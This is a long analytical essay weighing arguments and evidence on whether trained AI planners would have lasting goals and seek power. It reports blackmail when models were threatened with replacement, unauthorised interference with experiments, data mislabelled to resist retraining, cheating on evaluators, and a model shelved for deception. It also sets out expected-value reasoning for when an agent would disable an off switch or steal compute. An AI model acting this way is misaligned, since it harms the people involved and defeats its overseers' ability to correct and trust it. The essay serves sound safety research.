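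However, an AI may not need a one-year horizon to carry out a year-long project. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging job but can nearly always divide a project that takes years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might split up a large project while others did the pieces, using careful records in place of long memories. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But it could work for a lot of software, and then a forgetful scientist would be much less limited than Ngo imagined.

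Ngo's hope of handing alignment research to AI in time depends heavily on which kinds of work AI is slowest to learn. Slow progress on judgement would probably delay a takeover, but alignment research needs judgement too, since much of it consists of designing evaluations and weighing philosophical arguments. Some of the skills that would help in a takeover are easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer almost immediately succeeds or fails in a way that can be measured, so reinforcement learning can teach that skill much more easily than it can teach a system to recognise a good alignment proposal.

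## Whether a planner would have lasting goals of its own

Today's agents can keep working towards an aim for the length of a task. Premise 3 is the stronger claim that the planning serves lasting goals of the system's own. Planning well doesn't imply having such goals. A freelance accountant can plan carefully for one firm in the morning and its rival in the afternoon, and care about neither once both have paid.

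*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about two well-known arguments for takeover, warns against confusing two claims that sound alike:

- Task pursuit: for every task, there is some outcome that the system pursues.
- A lasting goal: there is some outcome that the system pursues on every task.

Any competent assistant pursues its tasks in this sense. One day it gets its user to a meeting on time, and the next day it investigates a scientific question. A lasting goal would have to be one it pursued on both days.

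### Cotra's story of Alex

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) is one of the most detailed accounts of how training could produce a lasting goal. In it, an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model, Alex, to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer. Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that Magma's training method keeps working as the tasks get harder, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She thinks a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. She didn't present the racing or the limited precautions as predictions.

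Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning on a very wide range of tasks, including maths puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice. People judge much of its work, sometimes with the help of automatic scores. Alex can't handle so many subjects by memorising what to do, so it develops a general understanding of the world.

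The model in Cotra's story also learns to make creative plans for open-ended goals. Magma, the company developing it, wants an AI scientist and designs the training to produce one.

Alex then works out that it is a model in training. It reads about machine learning, writes machine-learning code and constantly receives ratings from people, so it would be odd if it failed to realise this. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

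This knowledge is useful to Alex because the people who rate it make mistakes. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by lying about heliocentrism than by telling the truth. Whenever raters hold a false belief or miss a hidden drawback, a model that gives them what they reward will outscore an honest one. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". If Magma hires better raters or sets traps, Alex will behave well wherever Magma checks, but it will still be playing the training game.

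Finally, Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex, or even millions, to work on real research. The copies improve chips and software, which makes room for more and better copies. Before long, the changes are too fast and unfamiliar for the people watching to follow. They still reward Alex, but only for crude signs of success such as rising profits. At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing the process that delivers it than by pleasing anybody, so it takes over.

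Cotra's argument doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward. Alex might instead have picked up a jumble of drives, much as people came to want companionship and prestige. Whatever those drives were, Alex could pursue them more freely without Magma in charge. Cotra doesn't count on Alex being benevolent either. Magma couldn't tell from Alex's behaviour in training, because a model that wanted to help people would have had to play the training game as well as any other. And if Magma caught and penalised an early takeover attempt, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance.

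The story explains well why a capable model might learn to please its raters at the expense of what they want, but it is less convincing about why the model would have lasting goals. Cotra defines Alex's reward as a sum that stops at the end of each episode, meaning one run through a task. A model that cared only about that sum would not care what happened afterwards. To want permanent control of its rewards, Alex must have acquired a longer-lasting version of the goal, which the training didn't require.

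Alex also does not take over until its copies have pushed far ahead of human science, so the story is only partly about moderately capable systems. In its account, those systems would mostly look safe. Cotra recognised that both sides could therefore cite the same good behaviour for years and draw opposite conclusions.

### A target that nobody chose

Soares reaches a similar conclusion without relying on claims about reward. He argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system need not pursue the target its developers trained it on. His analogy is again human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their surroundings those wants led them to have descendants. When people later used birth control, it became clear that descendants had never been their target.

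This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations. Unlike in an ordinary failure, the system remains competent. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the model has no way to alter the tests. "Write working software" and "make the tests pass" then earn much the same reward. If the model can later alter the tests, it can make them pass without writing working software, and a model that learned the wrong goal will pursue it as skilfully as before.

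Soares admits that he gives even less argument for this claim than for his claim that long tasks require wanting. The analogy to evolution shows that a mismatch can stay hidden until new options appear, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch will be in an AI. Developers can also at least test a model for the mistakes they suspect, whereas nothing in evolution could detect in advance that contraception would be a problem.

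Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks the mismatch may be small. Image generators that learn from many examples almost never leave out the nose, the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing a face from memory. She suggests that if AI learned human values as well as it learns faces, the result might be good enough. She makes an exception for a model that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, which is much like the case Cotra worries about.

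A misgeneralised goal need not last. The coding model may have the goal of making today's tests pass only until the user closes the task. Soares concludes that anyone who tries to shut the system down becomes "just another obstacle", but that holds after the task ends only if the system still has the goal.

In his review of Soares's post, Byrnes described two ways a system with long-range wants might still be safe. It might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to choose integrity when the two conflict, as many people do. Or developers might design the long-range want so that turning against its operators never seems attractive. He thinks the second idea is sound in principle but doubts that it is practical.

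### Why a goal would outlast its task

*Two Tales* defines "Consequentialist Planning" more narrowly, as choosing actions to satisfy preferences that concern what happens after a training episode ends and that stay the same across contexts. The essay accepts that developers are training AI to pursue goals flexibly. But it argues that the two takeover stories need Consequentialist Planning, which is a much stronger property, and that nobody has given a good argument for expecting it.

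The essay objects to one of these stories, Cotra's, on the grounds that "reward" has a clear meaning only inside training. To keep wanting reward elsewhere, Alex, the AI in Cotra's story, would have to reinterpret it as something like the number stored in a particular data centre, and then care about that number for its own sake. It seems at least as likely that Alex would tell raters what they want to hear when there are raters, and otherwise fall back on the sort of behaviour that earned reward before. The essay compares this to people who lose their religious faith, who don't then devote themselves to whatever God would have wanted if he had existed.

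The other story is the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's account of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training only because this serves some long-term goal of its own. Part of Hubinger's argument is that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "make X happen" seems simpler than "make X happen, but only in this task and only until Friday". The essay replies that many goals have limits built in. Someone who wants to bake bread or win a chess match doesn't start with a boundless desire and then restrict it. Neither side can measure how simple a goal is for a network to learn, so it is hard to say who is right.

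Hubinger also argues that many long-term goals would make a model behave well in training, but there are few ways for it to have exactly the intended values. The essay answers with a parody by Quintin Pope, in which an image generator might secretly draw a llama in its early layers and erase it before drawing what the user requested. There are many possible llamas, so by the same reasoning most image generators should do this. The number of possible llamas matters only if there is already some reason to expect a llama, and the essay argues that the same is true of long-term goals.

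It adds that training should remove a lasting goal, because such a goal competes with doing well on the current task. Cotra's point about benevolent models is a fair reply. If a model with a lasting goal plays the training game perfectly, it earns the same reward as a model without one, so training has nothing to correct.

The essay accepts that a system with a temporary goal would have some reason to protect that goal, which might make it permanent, but says this reason isn't enough. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but may still decide against it because of everything else they value.

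Some readers doubted that a takeover requires such preferences. One pointed out that an AI able to break into computers could extend its episode indefinitely. He also imagined a typo in a page of instructions giving one copy of a model a dangerous goal, and that copy passing the page to many others. Another reader worried about AI that can read its own earlier thoughts, because a goal written down in one run could influence the next. These are good replies for present agents, since many of them keep notes and can start other agents, so a goal can persist in a file even if the model's weights don't contain it.

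Calling lasting preferences an assumption is also slightly unfair, because Cotra did argue that almost any motive would lead Alex to seek control. A commenter on another essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, made a similar complaint about people who call a conclusion an assumption when they find the argument for it insufficient. But Cotra's argument works only for motives that already extend beyond the task, so *Two Tales* is right that this step needs more support.

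### Weak pressures and an unclear bar

Grace mainly objects to the term "goal-directed". Customers, training and coherence may all push AI towards something that deserves the name, but these may be different things, and perhaps none of them would make a system try to control everything. A perfect utility maximiser would try to do so for many of the goals it might have. Real systems fall somewhere on a range, which she illustrates as running from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building "a vast mining empire".

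She calls systems towards the modest end "weak pseudo-agents". One might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would reliably tidy the house without looking for new ways to do it. A more sophisticated AI might run Walmart much as a good executive would, making forecasts and strategic plans without trying to manipulate everybody's brain. Customers have a reason to prefer such systems, because employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to those who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

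Grace also observes that every pressure towards goal-directedness has a limited strength that nobody has measured, and that nobody knows how much goal-directedness it takes to cause a disaster. In 2021 she argued that coherence exerts such a pressure. A year later she gave an example of an agent that responds to this pressure without becoming coherent. The agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences still go in a circle.

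She imagined that most demand would be for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. That part of her picture is out of date, because companies now sell agents and train them to persist at tasks. But customers who want an agent to persist don't necessarily want it to have goals that outlast the job. For example, few companies would pay for a coding agent that still had goals for a previous client's program.

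### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith has tried to specify the bar that Grace found unclear by listing the conditions under which an AI would typically "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic and unintended ways. The table shows how these conditions apply to a coding agent that has one week to rewrite a company's billing software.

| Condition | What it requires | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
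| Agency: planning ability | It can search for plans, compare them and carry them out | Holds |
| Agency: planning-driven behaviour | Its planning determines what it does in this case | Holds for most of the project |
| Agency: coherent execution | Its later actions carry out the plan and don't undermine it | Holds for a week, doubtful for months |
| Agency: considering rogue options | Its search includes plans for gaining power | Uncertain |
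| Motivation: concern with outcomes | It cares at least a little about what happens in the world | Holds, since it wants software that works |
| Motivation: long enough time span | There is time to gain the power and then use it | Fails for takeover, may hold for smaller thefts |
| Incentives | Going rogue looks better overall than the best alternative | Usually fails |

The agent may know that power is useful but never think of seizing it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), an earlier version of the list, Carlsmith compares this to fetching someone a coffee. A person doing that wouldn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting the coffee, and would reject the idea at once if they did.

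How far ahead an AI's goals must reach for it to seek power depends on the kind of power. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to steal extra computing power. A week is long enough for that, but a moderately capable system couldn't take over the world in a week and still finish its task. Carlsmith called the need for long-term goals a weak point in the classic arguments, which often assume that an AI will care about the entire future. Training a system to make money over the next year gives reason to expect only that it will care about the next year. However, developers might give a model longer-term goals by accident. For instance, a model trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

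To judge the incentives, Carlsmith compares the agent's best rogue option with its best alternative. If we treat the agent as roughly maximising expected value, it goes rogue when

p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > N.

Here p is the agent's estimate of its chance of success, A is the value it places on what it would gain, and I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. F is the value it places on a failed attempt, and N is the value of the best alternative.

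Suppose the coding agent cares mainly about finishing the software. It values finishing at 1 and has a 90% chance of doing so by honest work. Stolen computing power would raise the chance to 99%, but if the company caught the agent stealing, it would switch the agent off with nothing finished. An agent that didn't mind stealing would do so only if its chance of getting away with it were above 0.9/0.99, or about 91%. If it counted stealing as a loss of 0.1 or more, it wouldn't steal even if it were certain not to be caught. But if honest work could never finish the job, an agent that didn't mind stealing would gain by trying, however small its chance of getting away with it.

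Carlsmith expects agents that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, by default, because companies want AI that can do the work of a good employee. He is much less sure about incentives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how easy a takeover must be for such a small goal to motivate it. A moderately capable AI is unlikely to find takeover that easy. Carlsmith also thinks people can probably get a lot of useful work from systems that don't meet all the conditions, which supports Ngo's hope for AI that helps with alignment before it seeks power.

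### Task pursuit in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together for days on an aim that was derived from their evaluation but outside their authorised task (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many headlines said the AI had gone "rogue".

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), rejected the word "rogue". He said people had asked the system to do something and it had done it, by cheating. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* described the behavior more simply, as a system trying very hard to complete its task and finding it useful to hide information or influence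 the evaluator.

The critics are right that the agents weren't rebelling against anyone. But Woodward spoke before the investigators published what they found in the agents' written reasoning. Most of the agents they studied were trying to get past an automatic scorer rather than do the task as set, even though their instructions told them not to cheat. It is reasonable to call this "rogue" in Carlsmith's sense, though the word is misleading if it suggests malice.

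In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra accepts that the agents' drives are in many ways alien, but thinks it would be silly not to speak of motives and goals. Pre-training gives a model human concepts, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to pursue goals creatively. The agents also wrote out detailed plans and backup plans. OpenAI reported that training had directly reinforced some of their behaviour, but it couldn't have reinforced the whole plan, so Cotra thinks the rest of the plan came from general planning ability.

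The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the agents cared about a score that couldn't affect their training. Cotra answered that a model that tried hard only in training would be useless, so developers would keep training until they had one that tried elsewhere too. The agents' concern for the score is the best evidence for premise 3 in the affair, because training gave them an aim that their instructions didn't contain, and they kept it in a setting where it gained them nothing. *Two Tales* had doubted that a model would extend its idea of reward beyond training, but these agents extended it at least to an evaluation that resembled training.

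The agents also pursued their aim for longer than in earlier cases of cheating, which took minutes or at most hours. They worked for days on projects that might have needed weeks, and they gathered information and access that might be useful later. Some risked their own score to help the others, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own task. But some of these agents believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate.

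Other evidence suggests that the agents were only pursuing a task. They paid very little attention to humans, which Cotra found one of the most comforting aspects of the incident, though she suspects this could easily change. They also weren't planning for the long term. She expects that another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which would make it much harder to say that they were only pursuing a task.

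An agent might want the best score on whatever task it has, or it might want high scores in general. Most of what the agents did fits either description. The two kinds of agent would act differently if they could secure high scores on future tasks by giving up the present one, because an agent pursuing only its present task would refuse.

Many of the tasks in the evaluation were impossible, and Cotra thinks this mattered more than their subject, computer security. OpenAI described another agent that broke out of its containment and cheated on an impossible biology task. Carlsmith's comparison would lead us to expect cheating on impossible tasks, since an agent that wanted a good score had almost nothing to gain from honest work. Cotra said the way to find out whether the impossibility mattered more than the subject would be to repeat the evaluation with different impossible tasks, but the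 investigators couldn't because OpenAI had shut down the main model and wouldn't let anyone evaluate it.

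## Whether trained rules and obedience would restrain a planner

An agent could have aims of its own and still let people direct it and switch it off. According to premise 4, training can't reliably produce such an agent, because a good enough planner will get around its rules and habits of obedience.

### Obedience and paperclips

Towards the end of his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Deontological theories of ethics hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky thought that if this were a natural way for minds to operate, bureaucracies and books of regulations would work a lot better than they do.

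Ngo then turned to obedience. He thought a mind could just as plausibly have obedience as its rough goal as maximising paperclips, the stock example of a pointless aim that an AI might pursue without limit. If developers trained an agent on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected obedience to constrain it about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains people. People often act against that instinct, but he considered a constraint of that strength a pretty good start.

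Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to evolution, asking whether the obedience Ngo had in mind would be as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness, which people don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them pursue it. This is a good reply for language models, which learn what obedience means from human text before anyone trains them to obey. Understanding obedience doesn't make a model value it, but training can build on a concept the model already has.

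Yudkowsky's other argument applies even if developers could install any simple desire. The world is complicated, so reaching even a simple goal takes complicated behaviour. A planner can work out that behaviour from the goal, whereas a rulebook has to contain it in advance. Twenty yes-or-no observations can distinguish about a million situations, so a rulebook with an instruction for each would need about a million entries. Yudkowsky said people write regulations anyway because they don't trust an official to reason honestly from a goal.

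Ngo agreed and admitted that his original claim had been far too general. He only doubted that high-level goals about outcomes are more natural for a mind than high-level goals about conduct, and had never wanted to replace planning with rules. They stopped there, and three days later he suggested starting from a different point.

The rulebook argument is a good objection to a system made entirely of rules. It is a much weaker objection to a planner with one or two rules, because "do what the operator says" is about as short as "make paperclips" and also leaves the details to the planner. The harder problem is getting the short rule to keep its intended meaning in situations nobody foresaw.

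Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had read the log, added that deontology is more about coordination than optimisation. He argued that agents that follow rules are easier to reason about and therefore to trust, so people rightly prefer them and willingly accept a "competence tax" to get them. Ngo agreed that this was a good reason to want such agents. People's preference for them also suggests that companies could sell them, though it doesn't show that anyone can train them.

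### The shutdown button

A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. An agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes has a reason to resist. Suppose it values finishing its task at 10 and being stopped at 0, and there is a 30% chance that its operators will stop it. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can disable the switch without losing any points, it scores 10. The three-point gain is enough reason to disable the switch, even if the agent has no fear of death. If a failed attempt would certainly get it stopped, trying gives it the higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above 70%.

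Developers could try to fix this by awarding points for being stopped, but the agent has to let people press the switch without trying to make them press it. If they award 12 points, the agent does best by getting itself stopped, perhaps by alarming its operators. If they award exactly 10, it scores the same whatever happens to the switch, so it won't sabotage the switch, but it won't repair it either. Yudkowsky thought people might need to work through exercises such as these before they could see why he calls corrigibility "unnatural".

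The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed making the agent uncertain about what people want. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that its task is worth 10 and a 30% chance that the task is harmful and worth −10, and that its operators will switch it off exactly when the task is harmful. If being switched off is worth 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, while disabling it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the switch working as long as its operators know something it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that the agent will eventually have learned everything it can about what people want. The switch will then give it no new information, and if it still disagrees with its operators, it will again have a reason to resist them.

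He complained that people respond to these exercises by proposing an agent that optimises well without using explicit expected utilities. He thinks leaving them out would make no difference.

### Refusals in place of perfect values

Shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith defended a proposal of roughly this kind in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book argues that training will leave AI systems with strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith accepts that optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would end badly. But he thinks developers need only an AI that reliably follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, even if its motives are fairly odd, rather than one with perfect long-term goals. He compares this to image classifiers, which can make mistakes no person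 would make and still be reliable enough for ordinary use.

The agent he has in mind checks whether each action follows its instructions, rather than trying to maximise instruction-following over its lifetime. Someone with a firm rule against lying won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. Likewise, this agent would let people shut it down even though it couldn't obey anyone afterwards. In the example above, it would either never consider disabling the switch or count doing so as a loss of more than three points.

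How large that loss must be depends on how easily the agent could win. In Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume an AI so dominant that even a slight wish for more resources would motivate a takeover. Carlsmith most wants people to make systems of intermediate ability safe. These systems have few routes to power and may fail at all of them, so a moderate aversion can be enough to restrain them. Developers can also close some of the routes by limiting what the systems can access.

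Carlsmith concedes that companies will want some AI systems to pursue outcomes over years, and that this conflicts with the restraints. A planner that is trying to make money without breaking the law does better if it finds something harmful that the law doesn't mention. Alignment writers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem. If training closes each harmful route with 99% reliability and failures are independent, a system with 10 such routes has about a 10% chance of finding one open, and a system with 500 has a chance of more than 99%. Real failures wouldn't be independent, and a general aversion to seizing power would cover many routes at once. But a restraint that works at one level of ability may still fail at the next, because a more capable system has more routes to try.

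His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore narrower than it appears. He too thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives to refuse power. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to move quickly to a different arrangement.

### What reward does to kindness

Byrnes credits imitation for the niceness of today's language models but expects later AI to be ruthless. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates how much imitation contributes to ability with a partly made-up example in which someone asks a model for a difficult proof. Before training, the model's chance of producing a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰. Pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks raises it to 30%. On these figures, pre-training supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, and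 the model picks up human habits along with the ability.

An AI that learned only from reward would not pick up social norms the way people do. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer without social instincts learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. A planner without those drives would treat people like any other complicated mechanism. It might cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating helps it, but that is no reason to expect cooperation in the other 5%.

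As in Cotra's story of Alex, ratings can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that a model will drop at the first good opportunity. Byrnes thinks the lasting kind is far more common in language models only because it is far more common in human text. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, including cheating when the checks allow it. He suggests that gains in competence bring some ruthlessness with them, at an "exchange rate". Developers can lower that rate by fixing faulty checks, but he doesn't know whether they can get it to zero.

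His firmest predictions are about a future kind of AI, more like a brain, that doesn't learn by imitation. He makes an exception for an AI of this kind whose reward function makes kindness feel good in itself, as it does for most people, but nobody knows how to write such a function. He is less sure about language models.

One reader thought training could probably give language-model agents the character of good scientists or entrepreneurs, who plan a great deal and still avoid very dangerous acts. Byrnes doubted that such a character would last in his sealed-box scenario. His argument therefore supports premise 4 less strongly for moderately capable systems, which can work alongside people, than for later ones.

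### Character and consequences

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepts that AI might seek power but questions the hidden assumption that a model must pursue one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex than that.

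A critic replied that the argument never depended on the psychology of the latest Claude. The critic said that gathering power helps with almost any goal, and cited markets, biology and computer security as evidence. They argued that an AI with no tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough to do what its makers want. They added that if somebody did build a powerful AI without that tendency, somebody else could build a stronger one that does seek power, probably with less effort.

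A defender of Amodei distinguished between having an incentive and acting on it. A capable coding agent may recognise that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program, and still think only about code because training has shaped it to do that. He compared it to a person who finds an argument for taking over the world logically sound but isn't moved by it. People sometimes reason about consequences, as they had to in order to reach the Moon, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, while novices try to work everything out.

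The critic thought such cases taught little about consequentialism, and that cut-throat competition with no artificial limits would teach more. Such competition would be a reason to worry about AI that has to outcompete everyone else. But even if someone else will build a more dangerous system, it doesn't follow that trained character fails in a system that has it. The defender said he wouldn't want to risk building an AGI based on his own argument.

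### An assigned goal against a rule

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model played Alex, an agent that oversaw the company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goals. It also read that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair.

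Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 and GPT-4o in 15, while Llama 4 Maverick never did. In a separate scene, a model could leak confidential defence blueprints to a rival firm that shared its goal. Anthropic varied the conditions, with these results for Claude Opus 4:

| Condition | Harmful act | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Blackmail | 96% |
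| The same, with rules against it | Blackmail | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | Blackmail | 86% |
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Leak | 96% |
| The same, with rules against it | Leak | 75% |
| Conflicting goal only | Leak | 57% |
| Neither | Either | 0% |

The added rules explicitly forbade the model to use personal affairs as leverage or to disclose confidential information to outsiders. They helped, but the model still broke them in more than a third of the blackmail runs and three quarters of the leak runs. Models often wrote that an action was unethical and then took it. This is fairly direct evidence that premise 4 holds for the models of 2025, at least when a model has no other apparent way to reach its goal.

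Anthropic deliberately wrote the emails to imply that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody could overrule the executive in time. The researchers also revised the scenes repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more. They knew of no such misbehavior in real use. When another experimenter tried inputs closer to what Claude Opus 4 might really receive, the model committed blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs. But it accepted the change without trying to subvert it in only about half of the runs.

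Critics have objected to this kind of research as a whole. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares work on AI "scheming" to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, who called the methodology flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind complained of cherry-picked results. One defender of the experiment agreed that such work needs more rigour, but valued the experiment for showing that a model may do something terrible when the situation merely suggests that something terrible comes next, as in a story.

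Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model committed blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test. It also makes low rates of misbehaviour in tests harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

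### The same test on newer models

*From 8B to Frontier* repeated the experiment in 2026 with 22 models from nine developers, under up to five sets of instructions. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models committed blackmail in at most 1% of runs, even when told that no human would review what they did. DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94% of runs, and in 73% when told not to endanger human safety. The same kind of instruction reduced DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate from 95% to 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro committed blackmail in 95% of runs and leaked documents in 97%.

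Some of the strongest models did best in these results, which makes it hard to claim that restraints must weaken as models become more capable. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scene as a test, and a commenter suspected that this explained its perfect score. One hundred runs are also too few to rule out a true failure rate of nearly 4%. A model that passes one scene may still fail another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs.

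Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the earlier blackmail mainly to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When the model faced a dramatic situation as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in such stories. It behaved worse when the AI in the scene was not named Claude.

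Their attempts to fix the problem are evidence on whether rules generalise. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations very similar to those in the test. This only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI advised them, worked about as well. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

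The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against Byrnes's prediction for language models. But training on the test itself can improve a model's score without making it behave as well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped committing blackmail after such training, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The Jerusalem Post reports that newer Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5, have perfect scores on the test, and that Anthropic still considers the problem open. Haiku 4.5 also trained on similar scenes, so its score is weaker evidence than later models' scores.

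In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new failures. In one simulation, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment on another model, but its superiors had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs, but many openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers warn against using these rates to rank models because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

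In another experiment, models had to label transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate in the first case to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a valid label, which Anthropic allows.

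This result complicates the dispute over Amodei's essay. The model seems to have chosen its label for the effect on later training, which is consequentialist reasoning, but it did so to protect values that training had given it. Shaping a model's character can therefore give it a goal to plan towards. A model that deceives its operators isn't corrigible, even if it does so to protect values that Anthropic chose and that most people would prefer to a goal like making paperclips.

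### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which people had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its authority in pursuit of a task.

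This is evidence that a developer's next model can be less restrained than its last, even when the developer is trying to prevent that. It fits Byrnes's idea of an exchange rate, and it came two months after the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents ignored instructions not to cheat. But reports of the decision included no failure rates, and nothing in them suggests that the model was pursuing lasting power, since a model can also exceed its authority because it puts too much weight on finishing its task.

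The tests did catch the problem before release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The decision to scrap the model also depended on it behaving badly during testing, which a model better at deception might not have done.

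## How goal-directedness is measured

Much of the dispute depends on how strongly a system pursues an outcome and which outcome it pursues. Wanting, in Soares's behaviourist sense, comes in degrees, but he gave no way to calculate them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that there is still no precise mathematical definition of a goal, and that METR's time horizon tracks agency without supplying one. Researchers have nevertheless proposed several numerical measures, each of which captures something narrower than the everyday idea of having a goal.

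### Predicting a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict it. The paper proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

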